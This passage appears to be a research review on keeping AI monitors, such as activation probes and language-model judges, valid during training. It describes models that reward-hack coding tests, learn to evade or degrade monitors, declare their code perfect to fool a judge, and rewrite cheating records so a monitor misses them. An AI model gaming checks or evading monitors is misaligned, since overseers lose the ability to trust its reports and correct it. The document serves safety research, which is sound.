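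When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, choosing the one answer among thousands with the highest mean score eventually reduced quality. The other two rules prevented this, though in reinforcement learning they also needed a small penalty for departing from the original model. Adding a fourth reward model improved performance noticeably, but adding a fifth usually barely helped.

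Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied how much the ensemble members had in common and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. They used the reward models to choose the best of several summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's in 85.3% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

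Even after separate pretraining, all five reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. Reinforcement learning with the ensemble raised the share of list-formatted answers to about 50%, although only about 8% of answers in the human preference data had that format. On another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers far from the reward models' training data, and that all the models made the same mistake on such answers. A penalty for disagreement can't correct a mistake that all the models share, because they don't disagree.

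Afrin and Shihab make this exact by splitting each judge's error into a shared part c and an independent individual part u. With K judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

expected disagreement = Var(u)(K − 1)/K

The second line doesn't include the shared part, so judges can agree closely while all being wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be found from the scores without outside evidence of quality or extra assumptions. In their test on 120 mathematics problems, five judges together chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

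Choosing ensemble members from different model families does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a Qwen model with the average verdict of four evaluators, which were the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

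Probes on one network are even less independent, since they share its pretraining, fine-tuning and activations. They most closely resemble a set of linear reward heads on a shared network. In a comparison cited by *UMM-RM* (2025), linear ensembles protected less well against reward hacking than ensembles of separate LoRA adapters.

### Which kinds of diversity help?

Wehner and Fritz varied the data used to fit each probe. A developer can also place probes at different layers. These probes are not independent either, because a shift early in the residual stream carries through to later layers unless something cancels it.

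*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared four ways of combining layers when detecting sabotage by AI agents. One design averaged the scores of separate linear probes at six layers, and another did the same with small non-linear networks. Two more elaborate, joint designs took activations from all six layers and many tokens as a single input. On most of the larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, a large open model, the averaged linear probes reached 0.89 and the averaged non-linear ones 0.94, while both joint designs reached 0.98. This suggests that a probe can sometimes use relations between layers that averaging misses. The monitored models did not change during these tests, so the results don't show how long each design would last.

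Combining different types of monitor looks more promising. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averaged a probe's score with that of a small, separate text classifier. The pair blocked more attempts to get round the safeguards than either alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, although all three had learned from the same distribution of data. Drift in the monitored network's activations doesn't affect a separate text classifier or a probe on a frozen copy, but neither can detect anything that leaves no trace in the text.

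## Does a monitor stay valid if it is never used in training?

Keeping a monitor out of training avoids deliberate optimization against it, but the monitor can still become less valid as the network changes. Training against a different monitor can also change the text that the held-out monitor reads, and developers put some optimization pressure on the held-out monitor when they act on its results.

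### Why a pass means more when nobody trained for it

A thought experiment from March 2025 illustrates the case for keeping a test out of training. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an AI system, and 10% of them produce an aligned system, one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a candidate that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

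Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. The thought experiment assumes that a small change in weights can turn any misaligned network that fails the test into a misaligned network that passes. Training makes that change, so all 100 candidates now pass. Still only 10 are aligned, so passing the test is no longer evidence of alignment.

Bayes' rule covers both cases:

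odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The last fraction measures how informative the test is. It is 9 when the developer holds the test out of training and 1 when every candidate has learned to pass it.

| Use of the test | Share of candidates aligned | Aligned candidates that pass | Misaligned candidates that pass | Share aligned among those that pass |
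|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Trained on, no real improvement | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Trained on, most candidates improve | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Held out, few good candidates, weak test | 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% |

The last row shows the most obvious objection. If aligned systems are very rare and only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, holding the test out achieves almost nothing. The author accepts this but suggests combining several independent tests. If 1% of systems are aligned, a system would have to pass seven tests of this quality before it was more likely than not to be aligned. The tests' errors would also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with probes on the same network.

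### When training on the test is the better choice

Critics of the argument point out that training on a test usually makes it less informative but may also increase the share of candidates that are aligned. In the third row of the table, the test has become useless, but the developer is still better off than with the held-out test. Training would have to raise the aligned share from 10% to 50% for the developer to break even.

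The effect of training on a test may depend on timing. If a network's values become hard to change once they have formed, training on the test early, while the network is too weak to fake the result, might steer it towards good values that last. Training on the same test at the end might only teach the network to fake the result. Training on a bad test can also be worse than having no test. For example, rewarding systems for confessing few mistakes would favour a dishonest system that can deny everything over an honest one that admits the few mistakes it makes.

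The critics also object to the cost. With the held-out test in the example, 18% of candidates pass, so a developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. A company that can afford only one large run may have to deploy a system that failed. The critics would rather use a good test on cheap trial runs, to find out which training ideas to abandon, than only to accept or reject finished systems.

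In the refitting experiments described earlier, networks trained against a frozen probe learned to pass it while staying harmful, as the thought experiment predicts, but networks trained against refitted probes became much less harmful. The central assumption, that a small change of weights is enough to get round a test, therefore does not always hold.

### Training against one monitor can damage another

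Held-out monitors are useful only if they stay valid when the network trains on other signals. When training on those signals makes a monitor less valid, researchers call the effect feedback spillover. The term originally described feedback on one part of a model's text changing another part that it was not meant to affect.

In 2026, a small research group measured spillover between different kinds of monitor. The group trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on short programming problems. The only check on the model's code was a test that the model could see, so it could earn full marks by writing the expected answer into its code instead of solving the problem. Models that did not cheat passed at most about 60% of the tests, so cheating could raise a model's score.

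The group used two language models as judges. The weak judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, separated example cheats from honest solutions with an AUROC of 0.90. The strong judge, a DeepSeek chat model, reached 0.99. One version of each judge read only the monitored model's answer, and the other also read its reasoning. The group also used two linear probes, one trained on general data about deception and the other on human-written cheats and honest solutions to the same programming problems.

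In each run except the controls, the group multiplied one monitor's suspicion score, scaled from 0 to 1, by a penalty weight and subtracted the result from the reward for passing the test. The other monitors only observed. In the control runs, no monitor affected the reward.

The probes read a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B as it processed the trained model's text and then a question about whether that model had cheated. Any loss of accuracy therefore came from a change in what the trained model wrote, not from drift.

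Most monitors got slightly worse even in the control runs, probably because the model cheated more often and its answers no longer resembled the earlier ones. The group subtracted this decline before comparing the other runs. The table covers runs in which the model cheated in more than 10% of its answers at some point.

| Monitor used in training | Scores that other monitors gave to cheats | Other monitors' ability to separate cheats from honest code, relative to the control runs |
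|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | Little change, since the model hardly ever got past this judge | Mostly improved |
| Weak judge | Fell clearly for the same judge's other version, slightly for the probes | Declined for the probes |
| Probe | Sometimes fell for the judges, with wide margins of error | Declined strongly for all the judges |

Training against a probe may have harmed the judges more than it harmed the other probe, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Before the experiments, the group could not have predicted whether training against judges would help or harm the probes, or vice versa.

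To find out which monitors declined together, the group also estimated how far one monitor's score for cheats falls when the score of the monitor used in training falls by a given amount. When the strong judge's score for cheats fell, the weak judge's score fell by at least as much. The link was weaker in the other direction. When the weak judge's score fell by 0.1, the general deception probe's score fell by about 0.01. The estimates for the strong judge rest on very few cases, most of which lowered its score only from 1.0 to 0.9, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if a model learned to evade it completely.

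Across all the pairs, falls in the score for cheats were more closely linked than falls in d′. A held-out monitor was more likely to be evaded than degraded, as defined earlier. If that holds elsewhere, some of these monitors would recover much of their value with a new threshold.

One run had the opposite result. The group trained the model against the weak judge that read its reasoning, and the model began to declare repeatedly that its code was perfect. The weak judges stopped rating the cheats as suspicious. The strong judge still rated them as suspicious, but it also began to rate honest solutions that way, because the model praised those in the same way. For the strong judge that read the reasoning, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. With normally distributed scores, that would reduce recall from 92% to 14% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both probes scored everything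 as suspicious, so they could no longer distinguish cheats from honest solutions at all. At a fixed threshold, this failure would at least be easy to notice, because false alarms would multiply.

These results show that spillover can happen between monitors as different as a probe and a language-model judge. But they cover one model and one task, with a few dozen runs divided among many conditions, which is too little evidence to rank pairs of monitors by how safe they are.

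In a smaller experiment on flattery, a held-out activation reading moved in the opposite direction from the training signal. A student trained a Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer, with a penalty whenever a judge found the response deferential. The judge's score fell by 4 to 7 points out of 100, but the activations moved towards a direction associated with flattery, by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Nearly all of this shift again came from the text. When the student added the activation reading to the penalty, the reading fell by more than a full standard deviation, but the judge's score did not reliably improve. The reading had therefore been useful for finding a disagreement worth investigating while it was held out, but was no longer informative once it was part of the reward.

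### Drift reaches held-out monitors too

A held-out probe that reads the trained network itself can be affected by drift in the network's representations as well as by changes in the text. The frozen probes that lost accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning were, in effect, held-out monitors.

Taufeeque and colleagues, whose work on drift Wong and colleagues partly dispute, found a severe case in the same kind of programming task. With no monitor in the reward, reinforcement learning taught the models to cheat, and the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate cheats as more honest than honest solutions. The share of responses that called cheating acceptable also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%.

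Refitting the general probes after training didn't solve the problem, because the models' representations of this cheating no longer had much in common with their representations of the old deception examples. A new probe fitted to examples of the cheating itself reached an AUROC of 1.00, so the information was still there, but only someone who already knew what to look for could have found it.

### Looking at a monitor uses it up

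Keeping a score out of the reward does not keep it out of decisions. A developer who discards a network that fails, changes the recipe and tries again is selecting for networks that pass. Suppose ten training runs all produce misaligned networks, and each has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

This doesn't by itself contradict the 50% in the thought experiment, which already allows for misaligned candidates that pass by luck. If every candidate is an independent draw and the developer takes the first one that passes, the figure stays at 50% no matter how many fail first. But real training runs aren't independent, because they share code, data and their designers' assumptions, so each failure is also evidence that the whole approach is poor.

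Suppose, for example, that there is a one-in-four chance that alignment is fairly easy and 40% of the developer's ideas work, and that otherwise none of them work. The overall share that work is still 10%, and if the first candidate passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first five fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only about a 12% chance of being aligned, because the five failures make it likely that none of the ideas work, in which case any pass is a false positive.

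Choosing the highest score puts pressure on a monitor in a similar way, and there is a standard measure of how much. Rank all possible candidates by score and give each a position u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). A single random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n falls at u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all rank lower. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution, is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. The average of ln u for a winner is −1/n, so the result is

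ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.2 nats for the best of 2 candidates, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If 18% of candidates pass a test, taking the first one that passes amounts to 1.7 nats, so the developer in the thought experiment selects about as hard as someone who picks the best of 16.

Selection pressure grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and nobody can afford a thousand full training runs. This is a good reason to think selection is weaker than gradient descent, which can make thousands of small adjustments in whatever direction lowers the score. But checkpoints, data mixtures and training settings cost much less to compare than full runs, and a developer may compare hundreds without counting them as tests. The number of candidates also doesn't reflect how they were produced. A developer who studies why each one failed and uses that to design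 the next can learn far more from ten results than from ten candidates generated at random.

In a test described in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked the model to rewrite records of cheating so that the company's training monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one attempt, none of the tested cheats fell below the level at which the monitor reports a severe problem. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor. The difference between the two conditions still shows how much limiting feedback protects the monitor.

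### A holdout that survives repeated use

Statisticians face a version of this problem whenever they reuse test data. For example, a developer might measure the recall of 20 versions of a probe on the same 200 harmful examples. If every version truly catches 50%, chance alone moves each result by about 3.5 percentage points. If those errors are independent, the best version will appear to catch about 57%, because the developer has selected the one that happened to do best on those 200 examples.

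*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure called Thresholdout that limits this effect. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the holdout data only through the procedure. For each measurement, such as the accuracy of a probe, Thresholdout compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst has fitted the training data too closely, and the procedure releases the holdout average with a calibrated amount of random noise added.

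Either way, the analyst learns very little about individual holdout examples and so has little to exploit in later choices. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for a holdout of n independent examples from a fixed population, the number of measurements can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats that quadratic limit as the method's main restriction and proposes an alternative for a wider class of hypotheses.

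A simpler argument by Dwork and colleagues applies to a developer who sees only passes and failures. A series of k results has at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and the developer's next choice depends on which one occurred. If the holdout data have a probability β of giving a misleading answer for any candidate fixed in advance, that probability is at most 2ᵏβ for a candidate chosen after k results. Ten results therefore multiply the risk by at most 1,024. If β is one in a million, the bound is still about one in a thousand, but if β is one in a hundred, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Reporting exact scores reveals more than one bit each time, so it weakens the guarantee faster.

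Both results protect against overfitting to the labelled data, but not against systematic errors in the monitor itself. A probe that consistently misses one kind of deception will also miss it on fresh examples, and careful use of the holdout won't reveal the problem. The guarantee for Thresholdout also assumes that the population stays fixed, whereas training changes both the network's activations and its behaviour. A reusable holdout would therefore help a developer compare probes on one version of a network, without ensuring that the best probe will work on the next version.

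### The dispute over training on internals

Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train on a network's internals. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, takes the strictest position: developers should never train on what a technique reveals about how an AI system arrives at its output. The reasoning goes back at least to 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this argument and then defends some exceptions.

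Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues instead that developers need at least one test of what a model is really thinking that they have never trained on, and that they must not have trained on anything remotely similar to it. This permits training on some internals as long as such a test is kept out of training. The spillover experiments show how demanding the similarity condition is, because a probe and a language-model judge look about as dissimilar as two monitors can, and they still affected each other.

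The argument became more heated in early 2026, when critics accused Goodfire of planning to sell developers tools for training on internals. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes the aim as steering what a model learns from its data. Researchers would use interpretability to predict what each piece of data would teach the model, then intervene to change it.

In February 2026, one interpretability researcher made a broader case for studying training against activation-based monitors. The researcher argued that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and it is not obvious why proxies based on text should be acceptable when those based on activations are forbidden. Activations might also be used to specify goals that text can't, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than only because someone is watching. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest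 solution, so where good behaviour is easy to learn, a probe only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. Finally, lie detectors were not yet reliable enough to serve as a final test, so keeping them out of training might not preserve much of value.

In their strongest reply, sceptics said they expected companies to adopt any method that appeared to fix a commercial problem such as cheating, unless someone had already shown that it damaged monitoring. A company without a trustworthy held-out detector could not notice the damage. The two sides also disagreed about how soon this could happen. Some thought that adding a probe to a large training system would be difficult enough to discourage companies, while others estimated that it would take a few days.

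In the February argument, probes that developers refit during training were a greater concern than frozen ones, because repeated refitting might teach the network to become unreadable to any probe. The September 2026 experiments partly tested this prediction. Newly fitted probes detected harmfulness about equally well after training against frozen or refitted probes, but the runs lasted only 50 steps, and the prediction was about sustained pressure.

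Another contribution, from August 2026, defended training on probes under certain conditions but opposed training on the reasoning that models write out before answering. Human auditors already read that reasoning directly, and they would lose it as evidence if training spoiled it. Activations are unreadable without tools anyway, and a developer can hold back probes fitted on other data or at other layers, or fit new ones afterwards. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, and the toxicity experiments with held-out probes are consistent with it. But penalties based on probes also change the text, and in the spillover experiments every judge that read the text performed worse as a result. Before training on a probe, a developer would need to check the text monitors as well as the spare probes.

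### What Anthropic reports about its own practice

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning. According to the April 2026 risk update, Anthropic does not train against monitors that read activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning rather than activations. It used filters with access to the reasoning to select some training examples from earlier models, and a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes.

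The company compares its procedure to the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets. Audits, monitoring during training and monitoring after release serve as the test set, and nobody trains or repeatedly tunes against them. When staff find a problem this way, they build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use the evaluation to develop a remedy. They take the data for the remedy from a third source that resembles neither the test set nor the evaluation.

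This reduces the flow of information from the held-out monitors back into training but does not stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitors' findings influence training indirectly. For example, after early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed reckless actions, the company added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. It designed those tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not tune them against any evaluation. For some other problems, it has deliberately not trained a fix because it does not yet understand the cause well enough.

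An earlier risk report, from February 2026, describes similar rules for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not train the model on its specific test scenarios or on any data about the most serious kinds of sabotage it tests for. It also spent several person-weeks examining the model's internals. Anthropic thought this examination would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but not ones that appear only in situations it did not study.

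Policies like these depend on careful execution, and they have been carried out poorly for written reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) quotes Anthropic's August 2026 report, which puts the share of affected episodes at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the later Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had repeatedly believed it had removed nearly all such leaks, then found more. It had also trained several models on transcripts from a study of deceptive behaviour that it had meant to exclude, because it had set up its filters wrongly and nobody noticed for several model generations.

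Redwood Research, a safety organisation, estimates in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that finding the 8% error would have taken a few hours of work. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. Reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would almost certainly have been enough, since the chance of missing a fault that common is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier leak affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

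For rarer leaks, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes the reasoning in a sample of episodes, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the reward changes. A developer could test a held-out probe the same way by altering its recorded score. If the reward changes, the probe is part of training, even if the developer's policy is to keep it out. The test would find direct leaks, but it would not detect spillover through the text or selection by the people who read the results.

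## What labelled data does each option need?

Every way of keeping a monitor valid starts from labelled examples, which a developer needs to fit the probe, set its threshold and test the result. After an update to the network, the old labels often still work, and one kind of repair needs no labels at all. The developer needs new labels when the network starts to behave in ways the old examples don't cover.

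### Fitting, threshold and test

Training a probe, setting its threshold and testing it each require separate examples. A probe separates its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold set on them is misleading. Testing on the examples used to set the threshold makes the probe look better than it is. When Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini, they put no prompt in more than one of the three sets. They also varied the kind of request, measuring false alarms on ordinary non-coding requests to choose the threshold and testing only on coding requests, which are easier to mistake for cyberattacks.

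Setting a threshold for a given false-positive rate requires only benign examples, but sometimes many of them. With 100 examples, a target of 1% puts the threshold at the highest score, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03% to 3.6%. With 1,000, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.7%. Benign examples are easy to collect. If only 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, a developer can treat a random sample of traffic as benign, and the error in the false-positive rate will be at most a tenth of a percentage point. A threshold that balances false alarms against misses, like the one in the Gemini study, also requires harmful examples.

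### Running old texts through the new network

A label such as "toxic" describes a text, so it stays correct when the network changes. Refitting the probe means running the same texts through the new network, which takes computation but no new labelling. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used the same 1,500 labelled answers for all 50 refits and kept another 500, half of them harmful, only for testing.

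The same study suggests that a small set of labels is more useful for training a probe than for preference training. With the same labelled pairs, training Mistral against probes balanced safety and ability better than DPO did. DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs, the largest number tested.

Reusing old texts is not enough when the network's behaviour changes. For example, if the network starts answering requests for a bomb tutorial with a recipe, the original collection has no label for that behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise needed examples of the new kind of cheating for their probes.

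Even familiar behaviour can look different when the network produces it itself. Labelled texts usually come from people or other models (off-policy data) rather than from the monitored network (on-policy data). In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They fitted some lie detectors on the existing answers in Cundy and Gleave's dataset. For others, they prompted the Llama model to write a truthful and a deceptive answer to each of the same questions, and had a second model check the pairs. About 90% of the questions yielded a usable pair.

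The labelled texts need to resemble those the monitor will read. Detectors fitted on ready-made answers worked very well on other ready-made answers, but with the threshold set for high recall, they wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself. On-policy data is not always better, since at 70 billion parameters, detectors fitted on the model's own answers did almost as badly on ready-made ones. A change of topic has a similar effect. Detectors fitted on the MASK honesty benchmark flagged over 30% of Qwen models' truthful answers to Cundy and Gleave's questions at 90% recall.

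### Realignment without labels

If training has moved the activations without destroying information, the developer can leave the probe as it is and move the activations back. This takes a collection of unlabelled texts and both versions of the network. Write φ_old(x) and φ_new(x) for the activations that the old and new networks compute for a text x. The developer finds the matrix A that minimises

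Σ ‖Aφ_new(x) − φ_old(x)‖²

over the collection, then applies the old probe to Aφ_new(x). Most versions also add a constant shift c. With h for the new activation, the score becomes

w·(Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

This is also a linear probe, with weights Aᵀw, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same rule to transfer probes between different language models, with maps fitted on neutral text.

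In the earlier two-coordinate example, a harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1), a benign one has (−2, 1), and the probe's score is the first coordinate. Suppose training rotates the activations by 90° and then doubles the second coordinate, and the developer has two unlabelled texts, a recipe and a weather report.

| Text | Old activation | New activation | Old probe's score on the new activation | Score after realignment |
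|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | +1 |
| Weather report | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt | (2, 1) | (−1, 4) | −1 | +2 |
| Benign prompt | (−2, 1) | (−1, −4) | −1 | −2 |

The matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (−1, 0) maps the recipe and the weather report exactly onto their old activations. It also restores the scores of the two prompts, which were not used to fit it. A pure rotation would have ranked the two prompts correctly but put their scores on the wrong scale, at +4 and −4.

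The unlabelled text has to produce activations that vary along the direction the probe reads. With only the weather report, half of A would be undetermined. Ridge regression, the usual remedy, would push the undetermined entries to zero, and both prompts would then score 0. In a network of width 4,096, the developer needs at least 4,096 activations to determine A fully.

### The repair ladder

Duan found that fine-tuning damages many frozen probes, and also tested how much effort it takes to repair them. Duan ordered four repairs from least to most effort: realignment, score calibration, a small new classifier fitted on a few labels, and full retraining on labelled data. For each damaged probe, Duan recorded the first repair in this order that recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. For each combination of model, update and layer, all four monitors shared one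 realignment map.

In 105 of the 216 combinations of monitor, model, layer and update that Duan tested, the probe needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so Duan never had to try the repairs further up the ladder. The privacy probes, which had degraded most, needed repair in 51 of 54 cases and returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

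Two controls rule out the possibility that almost any map would have helped. In one, Duan replaced A with a random rotation. In the other, Duan shuffled the pairs before fitting, so each new activation was matched with the old activation of a different text. In both cases, the probes performed much worse than with no repair.

The result is weaker evidence about thresholds. Ordinary calibration rescales the scores without changing their order, so it doesn't affect AUROC, and a test based on AUROC could hardly have shown that calibration was necessary. It may sometimes be necessary, because least-squares predictions vary less than the values they predict. Realigned scores therefore tend to bunch towards the average, and an old threshold may miss cases it used to catch, so developers should check the threshold after realigning. The ladder also provides no evidence about how well a few labels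 would work where realignment fails, because realignment never failed in it.

Dingeto independently got the same result with the three stale probes described earlier, and the method also restored all six probes moved between networks trained from different random seeds. Each map used about 7,000 pairs of activations. Corrections confined to one or four directions recovered almost nothing, while corrections in 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly everything.

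Realignment also works between different models, which is harder than realigning two versions of one network. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved a probe from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, where it did about as well as a probe fitted on the larger model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) connects several models to a shared activation space. Probes fitted in that space on four models had an average AUROC of 0.966. On a fifth model, added later, the same probes scored 0.959 without any labels from that model.

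However, even perfect realignment would only give each text the score that the old probe gives it on the old network. The developer could get the same score by running the text through a frozen copy of the old network, though this would take more compute. Neither method can detect a kind of cheating that the old probe never learned to detect. Realignment also can't recover information that the network has lost.

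### How many examples, and which ones?

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how quickly probes improve with more examples. The probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT and monitored three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, up to 590 for each probe. The tests used 14 collections of conversations, each of a different kind, such as medical notes or everyday moral dilemmas.

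| Property | AUROC lost with 80 examples instead of 590 | Median number of examples for half of the possible gain | AUROC of a probe fitted on one kind and tested on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.01–0.02 | 22 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.01–0.06 | 22 | 0.86 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.08–0.21 | 164 | 0.80 |

Eighty labelled examples were nearly enough for probes that detect high-stakes situations and harmful replies. Probes for instruction-following needed several hundred, and with two of the four generators they were still improving at 590 examples.

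Checkervarty attributes most of this difference to coverage. For each kind of conversation, 7 to 17 examples of that kind brought half of the possible gain, whichever property the probe monitored. High-stakes examples of one kind also help a probe detect high-stakes conversations of other kinds. Failures to follow instructions have less in common, so a probe needs examples of each kind. For instance, one reply refuses a harmless request, while another keeps relying on an old document after the user has supplied a new one.

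This gives a developer a way to estimate the need in advance. Let K be the number of kinds, and let T be the average AUROC of probes fitted on one kind and tested on the others. Checkervarty multiplies the number of examples needed for one kind by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With four kinds and T = 0.98, R is 1.1, so one kind nearly covers the rest. With six kinds and T = 0.80, R is 3. The formula is approximate. It came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 collections of real conversations and 8 of the 13 collections of generated ones. It estimates the number of examples needed for half of the gain, and the full gain takes several times as many.

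More examples of the wrong kind don't help. When the generators received a definition of instruction-following but no description of the conversations in the tests, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples. With one generator, the probes did better with 80 examples (0.78) than with 590 (0.71). Real examples of the right kind raised AUROC to at least 0.99, while generated examples of that kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96.

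The figure of 80 understates the total number of labels. Checkervarty stopped training each probe when it no longer improved on a separate labelled set of 290 to 1,908 examples from the same sources as the tests. A developer without such a set would have to label one or accept a less well-tuned probe. The figure also excludes any labels needed to set a threshold, because AUROC is calculated without one.

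### Short examples and long inputs

The labelled data also needs to cover the input lengths the monitor will be used on. Kramár and colleagues fitted most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. It averages its scores across tokens, so adding 100 harmful tokens that score +2 to 900,000 benign ones that score −2 raises the average only from −2 to −1.9996.

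Training a probe on long attacks required no new labels. Kramár and colleagues made these attacks by inserting harmful requests into large collections of code, so each long prompt kept the label of the short one. The difficulty was computational, because training a probe on such long inputs took 22 times as much computation. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.3% when trained on long ones.

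A better design achieved nearly the same when fitted only on short examples. It uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3% of long attacks. But another design based on maximum scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The right design can therefore remove the need for long examples in fitting, but long examples are still needed to test whether a design works.

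When a rewritten text differs from the original in more than length, the label it inherits needs checking. Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as stories. This could have made some of them harmless, so they used an automated judge to confirm that each disguised request still led to a harmful response.

### What a label costs

Labelling is cheap when a language model can do it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fitted probes to predict whether an answer to a science question meets each criterion of a marking scheme. GPT-4o provided 3,766 labels for 500 answers at a total cost of about $2.43, or less than a tenth of a cent per label.

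Extra labels brought diminishing returns here too. On a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over both classes, the probes scored 0.77 with 50 training questions, 0.81 with 100 and 0.83 with 1,000. The labels were imperfect. Xie and colleagues agreed with about 91% of GPT-4o's judgements on a related dataset, and most disagreements concerned more subjective criteria such as completeness and clarity. Where such judgements aren't good enough, a developer has to pay experts. In the Gemini study, cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attacks and the benign requests that most resemble them.

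### Why deception is harder to label than toxicity

A reader can usually tell from a text whether it is toxic, and Wehner and Fritz used a text classifier to judge this. Whether a text is deceptive also depends on what the model believed and was trying to achieve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which it defines as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

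A model that appears to deceive may only be producing a trained response, as when a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice has no aim of misleading anyone. Other examples come from fictional scenarios that encourage deception, and it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the listener believes, so a single label can require a small investigation.

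Developers can reduce the labelling work by labelling something simpler, such as whether the model says something it believes is false. Smith and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient, partly because someone still has to establish what the model believes. They judge labels taken from a model's written reasoning similarly, considering them sound for the models of 2025 but not necessarily for later ones.

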